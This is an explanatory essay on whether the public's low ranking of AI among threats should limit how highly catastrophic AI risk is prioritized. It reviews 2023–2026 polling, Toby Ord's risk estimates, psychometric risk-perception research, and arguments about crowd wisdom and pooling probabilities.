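# Should public rankings of threats limit how highly AI risk is prioritized?

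## How low does the public rank AI, and what could a ranking constrain?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause a disaster on the scale of a world war or worse. In the extreme case, called AI catastrophe, the disaster kills a large share of humanity, causes human extinction, or permanently removes human control. A fairly small community of researchers, funders and advocates works to prevent this, and many of them consider it the gravest threat of this century. But the wider public in most countries names prices, jobs, crime, healthcare or war well before AI when pollsters ask what worries them or what will decide their vote, although large majorities also say they want AI regulated.

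One could argue that this gap should limit how highly AI risk is prioritized, because a democratic government shouldn't spend heavily on a danger its citizens rank far down the list. One could also argue that it shouldn't, because survey answers have no bearing on how dangerous a technology is. The first argument treats a public ranking only as a record of citizens' priorities, and the second treats it only as a measure of danger. Both assume that the public ranks AI low, which polls only partly support.

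### Worry, rank and votes

A threat ranking orders dangers or issues by how serious or important respondents say they are relative to one another. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when it competes with other issues for their attention or vote. Absolute concern is how worried people say they are about a threat when a pollster asks about it alone. Someone who lives on a fault line may be very worried about earthquakes but always base her vote on taxes, so her absolute concern about earthquakes is high while their salience to her vote is close to zero.

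*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that the magazine The Argument ran between May 29 and June 3, 2026. A quarter of them called it likely that AI would cause human extinction but didn't put AI among their two top issues. Overall, 27% called extinction likely and 6% put AI in their top two.

If 27% of voters expect extinction from AI and 25% expect it without ranking AI as a top issue, only about 2% both expect it and rank AI. Roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction therefore rank AI, compared with about one in seventeen of all voters. As far as one can tell from rounded figures, believing that AI will probably end the human race hardly makes a voter more likely to name it as a top issue. Most of the voters who do name it don't expect extinction, so presumably something else about AI bothers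 them.

In a year of rising prices and a war with Iran, a voter who can pick only two issues may still care about others, so "don't care" is too strong a reading of this. Jain's own explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affect their lives, after which opinion can move fast. He compares this to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Court did it.

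An older YouGov poll comes closer to a threat ranking, since it compared AI with other possible causes of human extinction. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult US citizens about nine such causes. AI came fifth, with 46% at least somewhat concerned, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), and just ahead of an act of God (42%). The 46% figure needs some care, because only 43% were concerned when the same survey asked earlier about human extinction in general, without mentioning a cause. It makes little sense for more people to fear one cause of extinction than to fear extinction itself, so naming a cause apparently brings out worry and perhaps creates some of it.

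### Where AI places now

The best single source on how AI ranks against ordinary political issues is a survey taken in the weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey, which reached 5,062 adults, including 3,917 registered voters, between September 28 and October 4. The voters said how important each of 16 issues was to their vote for Congress. AI came eleventh in the full list (Pew Research Center, 2026), with 44% calling it very important. The economy came first with 84%, followed by the future of democracy (73%) and healthcare (68%).

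AI's rank of eleventh out of sixteen understates its standing, because it scored close to abortion (46%), gun policy (45%), the size of the federal government (43%) and the environment and climate (41%). Three more points would have lifted it to ninth. It also finished above climate, though AI is usually seen as the lesser worry. Among supporters of Democratic candidates, 66% called climate very important and 54% said the same of AI. Among supporters of Republican candidates, 15% called climate very important and 34% said the same of AI. AI's overall place therefore reflects middling interest on both sides, while climate's reflects strong interest among Democratic candidates' supporters and very little among Republican candidates' supporters.

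When The Argument made voters choose their top two issues, only 6% included AI. A few months later, 44% called AI very important in a Pew survey. The results differ mostly because Pew let people rate each issue separately, so they could call AI very important without ranking it above other issues.

The meaning of a rank also depends on the length of the list. AI ranks 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck based on surveys from December 2025 to March 2026. That is nearly the same relative position as eleventh on the shorter list, about seven tenths of the way down. Blue Rose notes on the same slide that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the past year. The trend warrants some caution, because the firm doesn't say how large the rise was and its deck also tests which campaign videos win support for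 Democrats. An issue near the bottom of a list also has more room to climb than one near the top.

Pollsters agree much more about which issues rank highest. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported for Gallup on October 29 that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were the top three. Half of the 1,057 registered voters Gallup surveyed called the economy extremely important to their vote, half said the same of healthcare, and 47% said so of the war, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*, which cites a report in The Hill. Climate change came last of eleven issues, at 29%. In a survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership of the Associated Press, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

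The top concerns look similar outside the United States. In Ipsos' *What Worries the World* (2026), the leading concern in June was inflation in Canada and Japan, crime in Mexico and Brazil, unemployment in South Africa and India, and healthcare in Poland.

### The evidence that AI is climbing

By contrast, when the British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, rich and poor, just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Respondents most often feared lost jobs, loss of human control over advanced systems and misuse by bad actors. Many described scenarios in which AI "takes control", which is rare evidence that people who rank AI high sometimes have catastrophe in mind.

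AI's ranking above immigration in the survey is less impressive than it sounds. Gallup asked people in 107 countries, in an open question, to name their country's most important problem, and interviewers sorted the answers afterwards. In the median country, 1% named immigration. The two surveys asked very different kinds of question, so the comparison shows only that immigration preoccupies some countries rather than the whole world. The five-year horizon probably helped AI too, since people thinking about 2031 have more reason to consider AI than people thinking about their next vote, who focus on concerns like the price of fuel. The Public First result is also compatible with Ipsos's, because a third of respondents can list AI among several concerns while inflation or crime still leads in each country.

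American evidence supports the same side. In September 2026, the pollster Emerson found that AI regulation ranked just behind immigration and gasoline prices among the factors influencing voters' decisions, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*, which cites NDTV World. The wording may have raised the issue's rank, since "AI regulation" is a policy that people can want, not just a topic like "AI".

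Whether the public ranks AI low depends on the question. AI clearly ranks low when people must pick one or two issues to vote on. When they rate issues one at a time, it lands in the lower middle, level with subjects that have dominated American campaigns for decades. When they think several years ahead, it may already rank high. The premise that the public ranks AI low is also weakening, so an argument that depends on AI being a fringe concern will soon be out of date.

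However, AI could become one of voters' top five issues in a future election without any rise in concern about AI catastrophe. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds that the public worries mainly about misinformation, job losses and data privacy, and that fewer people are concerned about risks to human civilization. Much of the political controversy is about data centers. In Pew's survey, 61% of voters disliked politicians who support data centers in their area. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 42% of registered voters called limiting data center construction very important or the most important issue. Voters can feel strongly about this because of their electricity bills.

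### The specialists' ordering

The gap is between the public and AI risk specialists, meaning the researchers, funders and advocates who work on catastrophic risk from AI. Most AI researchers work on other things, so surveys of "AI experts" cannot be used to measure the specialists' views. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), for instance, finds wide gaps between AI experts and the public over employment, the economy and healthcare. Those disagreements are about how AI will affect ordinary life, and someone could take either side whether they think catastrophe is likely or absurd.

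The best-known ranking of the kind specialists defend comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers) within 100 years at one in six. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) discusses his figures for AI and pandemics, and AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) gives those for nuclear war and climate change. His figures put these risks in nearly the reverse order of YouGov's results.

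| Threat | Ord's estimate, next 100 years | Americans at least somewhat concerned that it will end humanity (YouGov, 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) | 1 in 10 | 46% |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 if engineered, 1 in 10,000 if natural | 53% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 66% (nuclear weapons) |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 52% |

On Ord's numbers, AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to bring about the worst case, and it accounts for about three fifths of the total risk. The exact ratio is unreliable because the estimates are personal judgments. *The Precipice* says that "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). Fodor (2020) argued that both AI and engineered pandemics pose much less risk than Ord claims. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) updated some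 of his own views, judging that climate risk was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had grown since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He also noted that the public had become much more aware of the dangers of AI.

Ord's ranking is also limited because it covers only the very worst outcomes. He thinks a nuclear war or extreme warming is far more likely to kill billions than to wipe out humanity. A specialist who counted every disaster that killed a billion people would find smaller gaps between the risks, and might not rank AI first. This may explain some of the apparent disagreement between Ord and the public. Many people who tell a pollster that they dread nuclear war are surely thinking of the war itself, not of whether humanity would survive it.

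### Four ways a ranking could constrain priorities

Suppose a government minister must divide a fixed sum between pandemic preparedness and the oversight of advanced AI systems. The minister's advisers would give most of it to AI, but in a new poll the public ranks AI eleventh among threats. What reason, if any, does the poll give the minister to depart from the advisers' recommendation?

A low ranking might be evidence about the danger. If millions of people, each with a little relevant knowledge, think AI is less threatening than a pandemic, the advisers may have overestimated it. But this inference holds only if respondents were answering a question about danger, and in Pew's survey they were answering one about their vote. The Argument's results show that the two can differ, since nearly everyone who expected extinction still ranked other issues higher. YouGov's list of extinction threats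 is a better candidate for evidence about the danger.

The poll might instead be evidence of what people value. Two people can agree on the probability of every threat and still disagree about what to protect first, because one gives more weight to harms that fall on people alive now, on the poor, or on her own children. If the public's ranking reflects what people care about, an adviser who ignores it substitutes her own concerns for theirs, however good her forecasts are.

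Another argument for using the ranking appeals to the public's authority. On this view, the minister should give weight to the ranking because the money and the risk are the public's, and the public is entitled to decide, even unwisely. The argument depends little, if at all, on whether people's beliefs are accurate. It does depend on whether a survey counts as a decision, as an election does, and that is far from clear. Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that others have reason to accept, whether or not they agree with it. A mandate, which is narrower, is public authorization specific enough to justify a particular policy.

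Last, the minister might read the poll only as a forecast of which policies will last. A program that voters don't care about is easy to cut, and a costly rule that no group supports may not outlast the government that passed it. For this purpose, salience and politicians' beliefs about it matter far more than absolute concern. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers in the spring which three issues would matter most to voters, 6% included AI or data centers, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. If the staffers underestimate voters' interest in AI, that mistake can still cause a bill to fail.

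These four claims can be true or false independently of one another. Suppose researchers found that most respondents had never heard the case for AI catastrophe. Their ranking would lose almost all its value as evidence of danger and much of its value as evidence of considered values. It would be as good a forecast as before, because people who have not heard the case also vote. Whether it would keep any authority is a hard question in democratic theory that polls cannot answer.

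### Whose priorities?

A ranking also has different implications for different actors. Governments tax and compel people, so all four claims apply to them, and the authority claim applies most strongly. A government that follows expert risk estimates when they conflict with the public's ranking is making an expert override, and it owes some explanation of why the override is legitimate.

Private funders spend their own money, so voters' authority over a foundation's grants is much less obvious than their authority over government spending. The public's ranking can still inform a funder about danger or values as well as it can inform a minister, and a funder who pays for work on legislation has to ask whether the legislation will last. A low ranking might even be a reason to give more, because many funders look for neglected problems, meaning those with few resources relative to their size,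 and expect extra effort to achieve more there.

Advocates can only persuade, so the forecast affects them most. They can campaign on AI catastrophe directly and accept a small audience, or they can reframe it by presenting it through concerns that people already rank highly, such as jobs or children. Blue Rose already gives campaigners similar advice, though about job losses rather than extinction. In its deck, it tells them that affordability and AI regulation are parts of the same problem.

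## Do public rankings express values that expert risk estimates leave out?

A public ranking can be good evidence of what people value even when they have the probabilities wrong. Someone who greatly overestimates the chance of a reactor accident may still be right that society should try harder to prevent dangers people can't avoid than dangers they choose. Expert risk estimates often measure expected deaths, which count a death the same whether or not the victim chose the risk.

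Most of the evidence that ordinary people draw such distinctions comes from the psychometric paradigm, in which psychologists ask people to rate a long list of hazards numerically and then look for the features that explain why some seem riskier than others.

### How the hazard studies worked

In the late 1960s the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from economic data how much risk people accept in return for a benefit. He estimated that they accept about a thousand times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, to judge the risks, benefits and acceptable risk levels of 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought that current risks were too high. There was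 little systematic relationship between how risky and how beneficial they thought an activity was.

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein then compared lay people's judgments of risk with those of experts. Participants ranked 30 items by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students ranked nuclear power first, while members of the Active Club, a business and professional club, ranked it eighth. A small group of professional risk assessors judged nuclear power much less risky than the lay groups did, and judged surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier.

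The researchers next checked whether people were just estimating deaths. They found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' scores followed these estimates so closely that the researchers inferred that experts treated risk as another word for annual deaths. The lay scores followed them only moderately. Ignorance of death tolls can't fully explain this weaker match, because League members and students also estimated deaths in an average year, and their lowest estimate was for nuclear power.

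To find out what else lay people were responding to, the researchers had all four groups rate each hazard on nine scales. Three covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, can control it, and understand it. Three more covered whether the hazard kills one person at a time or many at once, whether death comes quickly, and how likely an accident is to be fatal. The last three covered novelty, scientific knowledge, and whether people can think about the hazard calmly or feel dread.

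Many of these ratings rise and fall together. Risks that people face voluntarily, for instance, usually seem familiar and controllable. The researchers used factor analysis, which replaces many correlated ratings with a few underlying scales, and found that two scales were enough. The first, called "dread", is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The second, called "unknown", is high for hazards that seem new and poorly understood, with effects that take time to appear. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic.

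Later work supports the link between such ratings and perceived risk better than it supports the two factors. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) found that the nine scales explained 82% of the variation in average perceived risk across 1,004 sources of risk. But a single factor accounted for most of this, and several of the "unknown" scales were also tied to it. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025), 382 people rated 24 hazards, including new ones such as fake news. Both factors appeared in the averaged ratings but had only modest support in individuals' answers.

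*Public health crisis as a stress test* covers American perceptions of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. For half of these topics, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. These two features also have the clearest moral significance. When researchers bundle them into "dread", they can't easily tell an objection to being exposed without consent from fear.

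### Values or mistakes?

In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic warned that well-intended policies may fail if their makers don't understand how people think about risk. He also argued that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts do. Lay people care whether a risk is voluntary, fair and controllable and whether it could end in catastrophe, and a count of expected deaths omits all of this.

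His best evidence is that the experts and the lay groups gave similar ratings on the nine scales. The experts agreed with the lay groups that nuclear power was involuntary and dreaded, but those features did not affect their risk scores. The groups apparently disagreed about what should count as risk, which is at least partly a question of values.

However, concern about catastrophic potential mixes a value, such as the view that a thousand deaths in one accident are worse than a thousand separate deaths, with a belief about how many people an accident would kill, which can be false. When the researchers asked about a disastrous year for nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter implied at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths.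 That figure leaves out cancers that appear years later, and it may have been too low, but 100,000 is about thirty times as many. *Rating the Risks* concludes that the potential for disaster explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its usual death toll.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's collected papers, that experts and lay people disagree about risks mainly because lay people get facts wrong. In his view, lay people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and they notice a technology's risks but overlook its benefits. He wanted governments to respond to people's values but not to their mistakes.

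When Slovic and his collaborators had students and members of the League of Women Voters judge how often 41 causes of death occur, people overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimated quiet ones such as diabetes. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey also found a very strong inverse relationship between the risks and benefits that individuals perceived. Real technologies don't follow this pattern, since societies tolerate many dangerous ones because they are useful. It seems more likely that people base both judgments on one overall feeling about a technology. In *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, Finucane and colleagues (2000) found that telling people only about a technology's benefits could change their view of its risks.

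Dan Kahan, also a legal scholar, rejected Sunstein's sharp division between values and mistakes. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), which Slovic co-wrote, he argued that people's beliefs about danger follow their cultural worldviews. People who value equality and solidarity tend to believe that industry is dangerous, while those who value hierarchy and individual enterprise doubt it because restrictions on industry threaten a way of life they admire. On this account, a risk ranking expresses a view of how society should be organized, even when people phrase it as a claim about danger.

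In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Kahan and colleagues (2012) tested whether people disagree about climate change because some of them understand science poorly. Among the 1,540 American adults in the study, those with better scientific and mathematical skills agreed with one another less, whereas they should have agreed more if poor understanding were the cause.

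When people's values shape their beliefs about a risk, better information may well not close the gap between them and experts, but that doesn't make their beliefs any truer. Suppose a man denies global warming because he dislikes regulation. A government can respect that value by choosing a climate policy with fewer rules, but it would be strange to respect it by assuming that the climate is safer than it is.

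Kahan's theory also has less disagreement to explain about AI, at least so far. In Pew's pre-election survey, supporters of the two parties' candidates disagreed far less about the importance of AI than about the importance of climate change. But party is a rough stand-in for worldview, and the gap on AI could widen as the parties take sides on regulation.

### Why isn't AI at the top?

AI catastrophe fits the profile of a dreaded hazard about as well as nuclear power did. A few companies would be imposing the danger on everybody else, most people exposed to it cannot control it, and it could kill a large share of humanity at once. It is also new, and scientists disagree about how it would happen. If these features drive how the public judges risks, people should put AI near the top of any list of dangers, but it came only fifth of nine when YouGov asked Americans about causes of extinction.

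Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues applied the classic method to AI in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In April 2025, they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards from 1 to 7 for overall risk and on nine other scales. They then averaged the ratings on those nine scales into dread and unknown scores.

| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
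|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Workers found generative AI easily the most unknown of the seven, but they rated only internet browsing as less risky. They dreaded AI slightly more than phishing, yet rated it more than two points less risky.

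Individual workers who dreaded generative AI more also rated it riskier. The correlation was 0.47, the highest for any of the hazards, so dread accounted for about a fifth of the variation in their risk ratings. How unknown AI seemed was almost uncorrelated with those ratings (−0.05). Novelty therefore gives little reason to expect a high ranking, and the prediction has to rest on dread, on which AI placed only fourth.

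The workers were also rating generative AI, which is quite different from AI catastrophe. The questionnaire defined it as software that creates text, images or video, and gave ChatGPT and Copilot as examples. Many workers presumably used such tools by choice and found them helpful, whereas phishing and identity theft are crimes with no benefit to the victim. If people see a technology as less risky when they see it as more beneficial, AI would seem mild compared with those crimes. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, which applies the psychometric paradigm to tasks that people might hand over to AI, notes that people may not see AI as a hazard at all.

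Research on everyday AI can't show how people would judge catastrophic AI. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) covers studies of AI built for particular tasks, mostly in health, consumer behavior and finance. It identifies familiarity, trust and privacy as important influences, but finds little systematic research on how people form their views. To test the theory more fairly, researchers could describe an AI catastrophe to people and have them rate it alongside a nuclear war and an engineered pandemic.

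Another explanation is that people care more about harms that are already happening. In three online experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed different accounts of AI risk to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to a summary by DIZH, a digitalization initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants worried more about immediate risks such as job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, and their concern about present problems stayed high even after they read dramatic warnings.

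Ranking job losses from AI above human extinction might reflect a value, since some people think victims alive today have a stronger claim than possible future victims. But it could equally reflect a belief about probability. People who think AI will almost certainly cost jobs and probably won't kill everyone have reason to worry more about jobs, however much moral weight they give the future.

### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

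Specialists often rank AI first because they consider extinction far worse than any disaster that leaves survivors. If most people disagree, a ranking like Toby Ord's, which counts only disasters from which civilization never recovers, depends on a value the public doesn't share.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) examined whether people think extinction is uniquely bad, using a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. People naturally call the last outcome the worst. The harder question is whether more is lost between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. A person who chooses the second and third thinks extinction is uniquely bad, because killing the remaining 20% adds relatively few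 deaths but also removes everyone who might have lived afterwards.

Fewer than a quarter of participants found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version. Nearly half did when the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them, which suggests that the thought of mass death had been distracting participants from the lost future. About half also did when the researchers explained that survivors would recover and humanity would go on for a very long time, whereas extinction would be final. When the researchers added that the future would be far better than the present, the share was around three quarters. Most of a separate group already committed to preventing such catastrophes found extinction uniquely bad without this prompting.

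I doubt that the first answers are simply the public's real values and the later ones simply the result of leading questions. Reminding people that the dead have no descendants doesn't introduce a new value, because it only points out a consequence they may have overlooked. Telling them that humanity will flourish for ages also gives them a forecast, which they might reasonably reject. Someone who expects the future to be miserable can share the specialists' values completely and still see no special loss in extinction.

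### Taking a rank apart

Suppose people score each threat by multiplying its probability, its severity and a moral weight for features such as whether it is imposed on its victims. Ana gives climate change and AI a moral weight of 1 each. She thinks serious climate harm is 80% likely and rates its severity at 10, so it scores 8. She thinks AI catastrophe is 5% likely and rates its severity at 100, so it scores 5. She therefore ranks climate first.

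Ben accepts all of Ana's numbers, but he doubles AI's score because a few companies are imposing the danger on everyone else. AI then scores 10 and comes first. Chloe doesn't double the score, but she thinks an AI catastrophe is 10% likely, so her score for AI is also 10. Dev doubles the score as Ben does, but thinks the probability is only 2%.

| Respondent | Probability of AI catastrophe | Moral weight on AI | AI's score | Ranked first (climate scores 8) |
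|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 1 | 5 | Climate |
| Ben | 5% | 2 | 10 | AI |
| Chloe | 10% | 1 | 10 | AI |
| Dev | 2% | 2 | 4 | Climate |

A ranking alone can't show whether people disagree about facts or values. A pollster who records only the order would group Ben with Chloe and Ana with Dev, even though Ben shares Ana's beliefs and Dev's values. With severity fixed at 100, AI comes first whenever the probability multiplied by the moral weight exceeds 8%, and many combinations of belief and value meet that condition.

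The difference matters to a minister who wants to respect the public's values without adopting its errors. Good evidence that the probability was 5% would give Chloe a reason to put climate first. It would not give Ben one, because he already accepts that figure, and the minister could answer him only with a moral argument.

Ben's extra weight can be challenged in this way, because climate harm is imposed too, often on poor people who did little to cause it and on people not yet born. If he doubles both scores, climate has 16 and AI has 10, which restores Ana's order. To keep AI first, he must think it deserves more than 1.6 times the extra weight climate gets, perhaps because most people contribute a little to warming while very few build advanced AI. He should also check that he didn't already count the lack of consent when he scored severity.

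Severity, like the moral weight, depends partly on values. How many people a catastrophe would kill is a factual question, but whether the loss of future generations makes it ten or a thousand times as bad is largely a value judgment. Experts who report a single severity score have already made that judgment for the public.

Experts' rankings are ambiguous in the same way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts about 24 risks. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when the experts chose the three areas that concerned them most, but twentieth by severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could choose their top concerns from the whole list. They may also have considered things that the severity scale didn't measure, as Slovic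 said lay people do.

Pollsters could avoid much of the ambiguity by asking separately how likely a threat is, how bad it would be, and how much more society should do to prevent it if people can't opt out of it. The League members in 1978 answered a question close to the last one when they said what level of risk would be acceptable. Group exercises in which informed citizens rank risks can reveal more, since participants have time to explain their reasons.

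Slovic found that expected deaths leave out voluntariness, fairness, control and catastrophic potential. Those values would mostly move AI catastrophe up the list, so a minister who wants to defend a low ranking on moral grounds needs different ones, such as a strong preference for helping people alive now or the view that losing humanity's future adds little to the harm of the deaths in the catastrophe. Some citizens hold those views, but a poll that ranks AI eleventh doesn't show how many.

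## Should specialists lower their estimates because the public ranks AI low?

A low public ranking of AI reveals something about people's values, but it is a poor reason for specialists to lower their estimates of the danger. A specialist who puts the chance of AI catastrophe this century at 10% could sensibly lower her estimate somewhat if most people thought the chance was smaller, since she may have made a mistake. But many people who rank AI low still give it a probability as high as hers. She has a much better reason to reconsider if skilled forecasters study the same arguments for months and still think AI very unlikely to kill everyone, as happened in 2022.

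### When is a majority worth following?

The classic argument for trusting a crowd is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group votes on a yes-or-no question with a right answer, that each member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that members' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%.

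The same arithmetic also works in reverse. If each member of a group of 101 has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time. So the size of a majority is reassuring only if there is some reason to think the group's members do better than chance on the question. Most people can tell whether prices are rising because they go shopping, but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, and few people have studied how AI systems are trained. Many presumably rely on a rule of thumb, such as that scares about new technology usually come to nothing, and if that rule fails for AI, everyone who relies on it will make the same mistake.

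That also means the responses aren't independent. If a thousand respondents got their view of AI from the same film, a pollster who interviews them all learns little more than what was in the film. Specialists aren't independent either, since they read the same few books and often work in the same few organizations, so agreement among two hundred of them is much weaker evidence than two hundred independent judgments would be.

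Even if members of the public were competent and judged independently, their ranking of threats wouldn't show how dangerous they think AI is. Someone who picks nuclear war as the greatest threat may also think AI is dangerous.

### Who counts as a peer?

Philosophers usually study disagreement between two people rather than among a crowd. In an example by David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One concludes that each person owes $43, and the other concludes that it's $45. Christensen thinks both should lose most of their confidence in their answers, since neither has special reason to think the other made the mistake.

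Adam Elga defended a general version of this, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He counts someone as your epistemic peer on a question if, before hearing her answer, you would have thought the two of you equally likely to be wrong in a disagreement. On his view, you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Thomas Kelly objected that this ignores what the evidence supports. If two friends get different totals for a bill, the one who added correctly has a better reason for her answer, even though both feel equally sure. Kelly later held that disagreement is evidence, but that people should weigh it together with the evidence they started with.

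None of these philosophers would count a typical survey respondent as the specialist's peer on AI, because the respondent has probably spent a minute on the question. This doesn't reflect on anyone's intelligence, and the specialist isn't a nurse's peer on running a hospital ward either.

However, the specialist can't reject someone as a peer merely because that person thinks AI is safe. If she could, nobody would ever have to learn from disagreement. Elga does allow something close to such a rejection when two people disagree about many connected issues, as people do over abortion, because they then agree on too little to establish that they are equally reliable. Disagreement about AI risk is partly like this, since people who find AI extinction far-fetched often also expect slower progress and doubt that an AI system would pursue goals of its own. But the specialist will eventually be able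 to check some of these connected claims, particularly those about progress, and see how accurate her critics were.

### Averaging log-odds

A person who isn't a peer may still deserve some weight. One common way to combine two probabilities is to average their log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9 and a 1% chance has odds of 1 to 99. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about −2.20 for 10% and −4.60 for 1%. If the outsider's weight is *w*, then:

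pooled log-odds = (1 − *w*) × specialist's log-odds + *w* × outsider's log-odds

Suppose the specialist's estimate is 10%, the outsider's is 1%, and the outsider gets a weight of 0.2. Their weighted average log-odds are 0.8 × (−2.20) + 0.2 × (−4.60), or about −2.68. That is odds of roughly 1 to 14.5, so the specialist moves to about 6.4%. With equal weights she would move to 3.2%. Averaging the percentages with a weight of 0.2 would lower her estimate only to 8.2%, because on that scale 1% is hardly different from one in a million.

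If both people's estimates miss the same correct value by random, independent amounts, the expected squared error of the pooled log-odds is smallest when each person's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of their error. A weight of 0.2 is then right for the outsider only if the variance of her error is four times the specialist's, which means that she typically misses by twice as much. That weight would be too high for a survey respondent who had never thought about AI extinction, but it could be too low if specialists share a large bias.

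The outsider's estimate deserves even less weight if the two people's errors are correlated, perhaps because they have seen some of the same news coverage. At a correlation of 0.25, its best weight falls from 0.2 to 0.125, and the specialist moves only to 7.6%. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is zero. The specialist should also check whether she has already allowed for public skepticism. If she lowered her estimate from 20% to 10% because so many people doubted her, pooling again would count the same doubts twice.

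All of this assumes that the public's view really is 1%.

### What probability does the public give?

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, asked 2,407 American adults in June 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance. But the median was 15% and the mean was 26%, because many respondents gave much higher figures. The median answer was higher than Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, even though his estimate also covers outcomes other than extinction.

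If the specialist pools her 10% with the public's median at a weight of 0.2, she moves up to about 11%. (She couldn't average everybody's log-odds, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and a single respondent who answered 0% would drag the whole result to zero.)

People can rank AI low and still think it dangerous, because a rank shows only how AI compares with the other items on the list. In another poll by Rethink Priorities (2023), conducted in April 2023, only 4% of Americans picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war, and AI came last of the five specific threats listed. Yet 22% thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. Most of them must have thought something else was even more likely. Someone who gives AI a 15% chance of causing extinction can rank it last, and someone who gives it 0.1% can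 rank it first, depending on how likely they think the other threats are.

Another problem with the British evidence is that people can't rank a threat that doesn't occur to them. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. Climate change came up most often (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). AI came up in 9% of answers. In 2023, when YouGov let Britons choose up to three causes from a list, about 17% chose AI.

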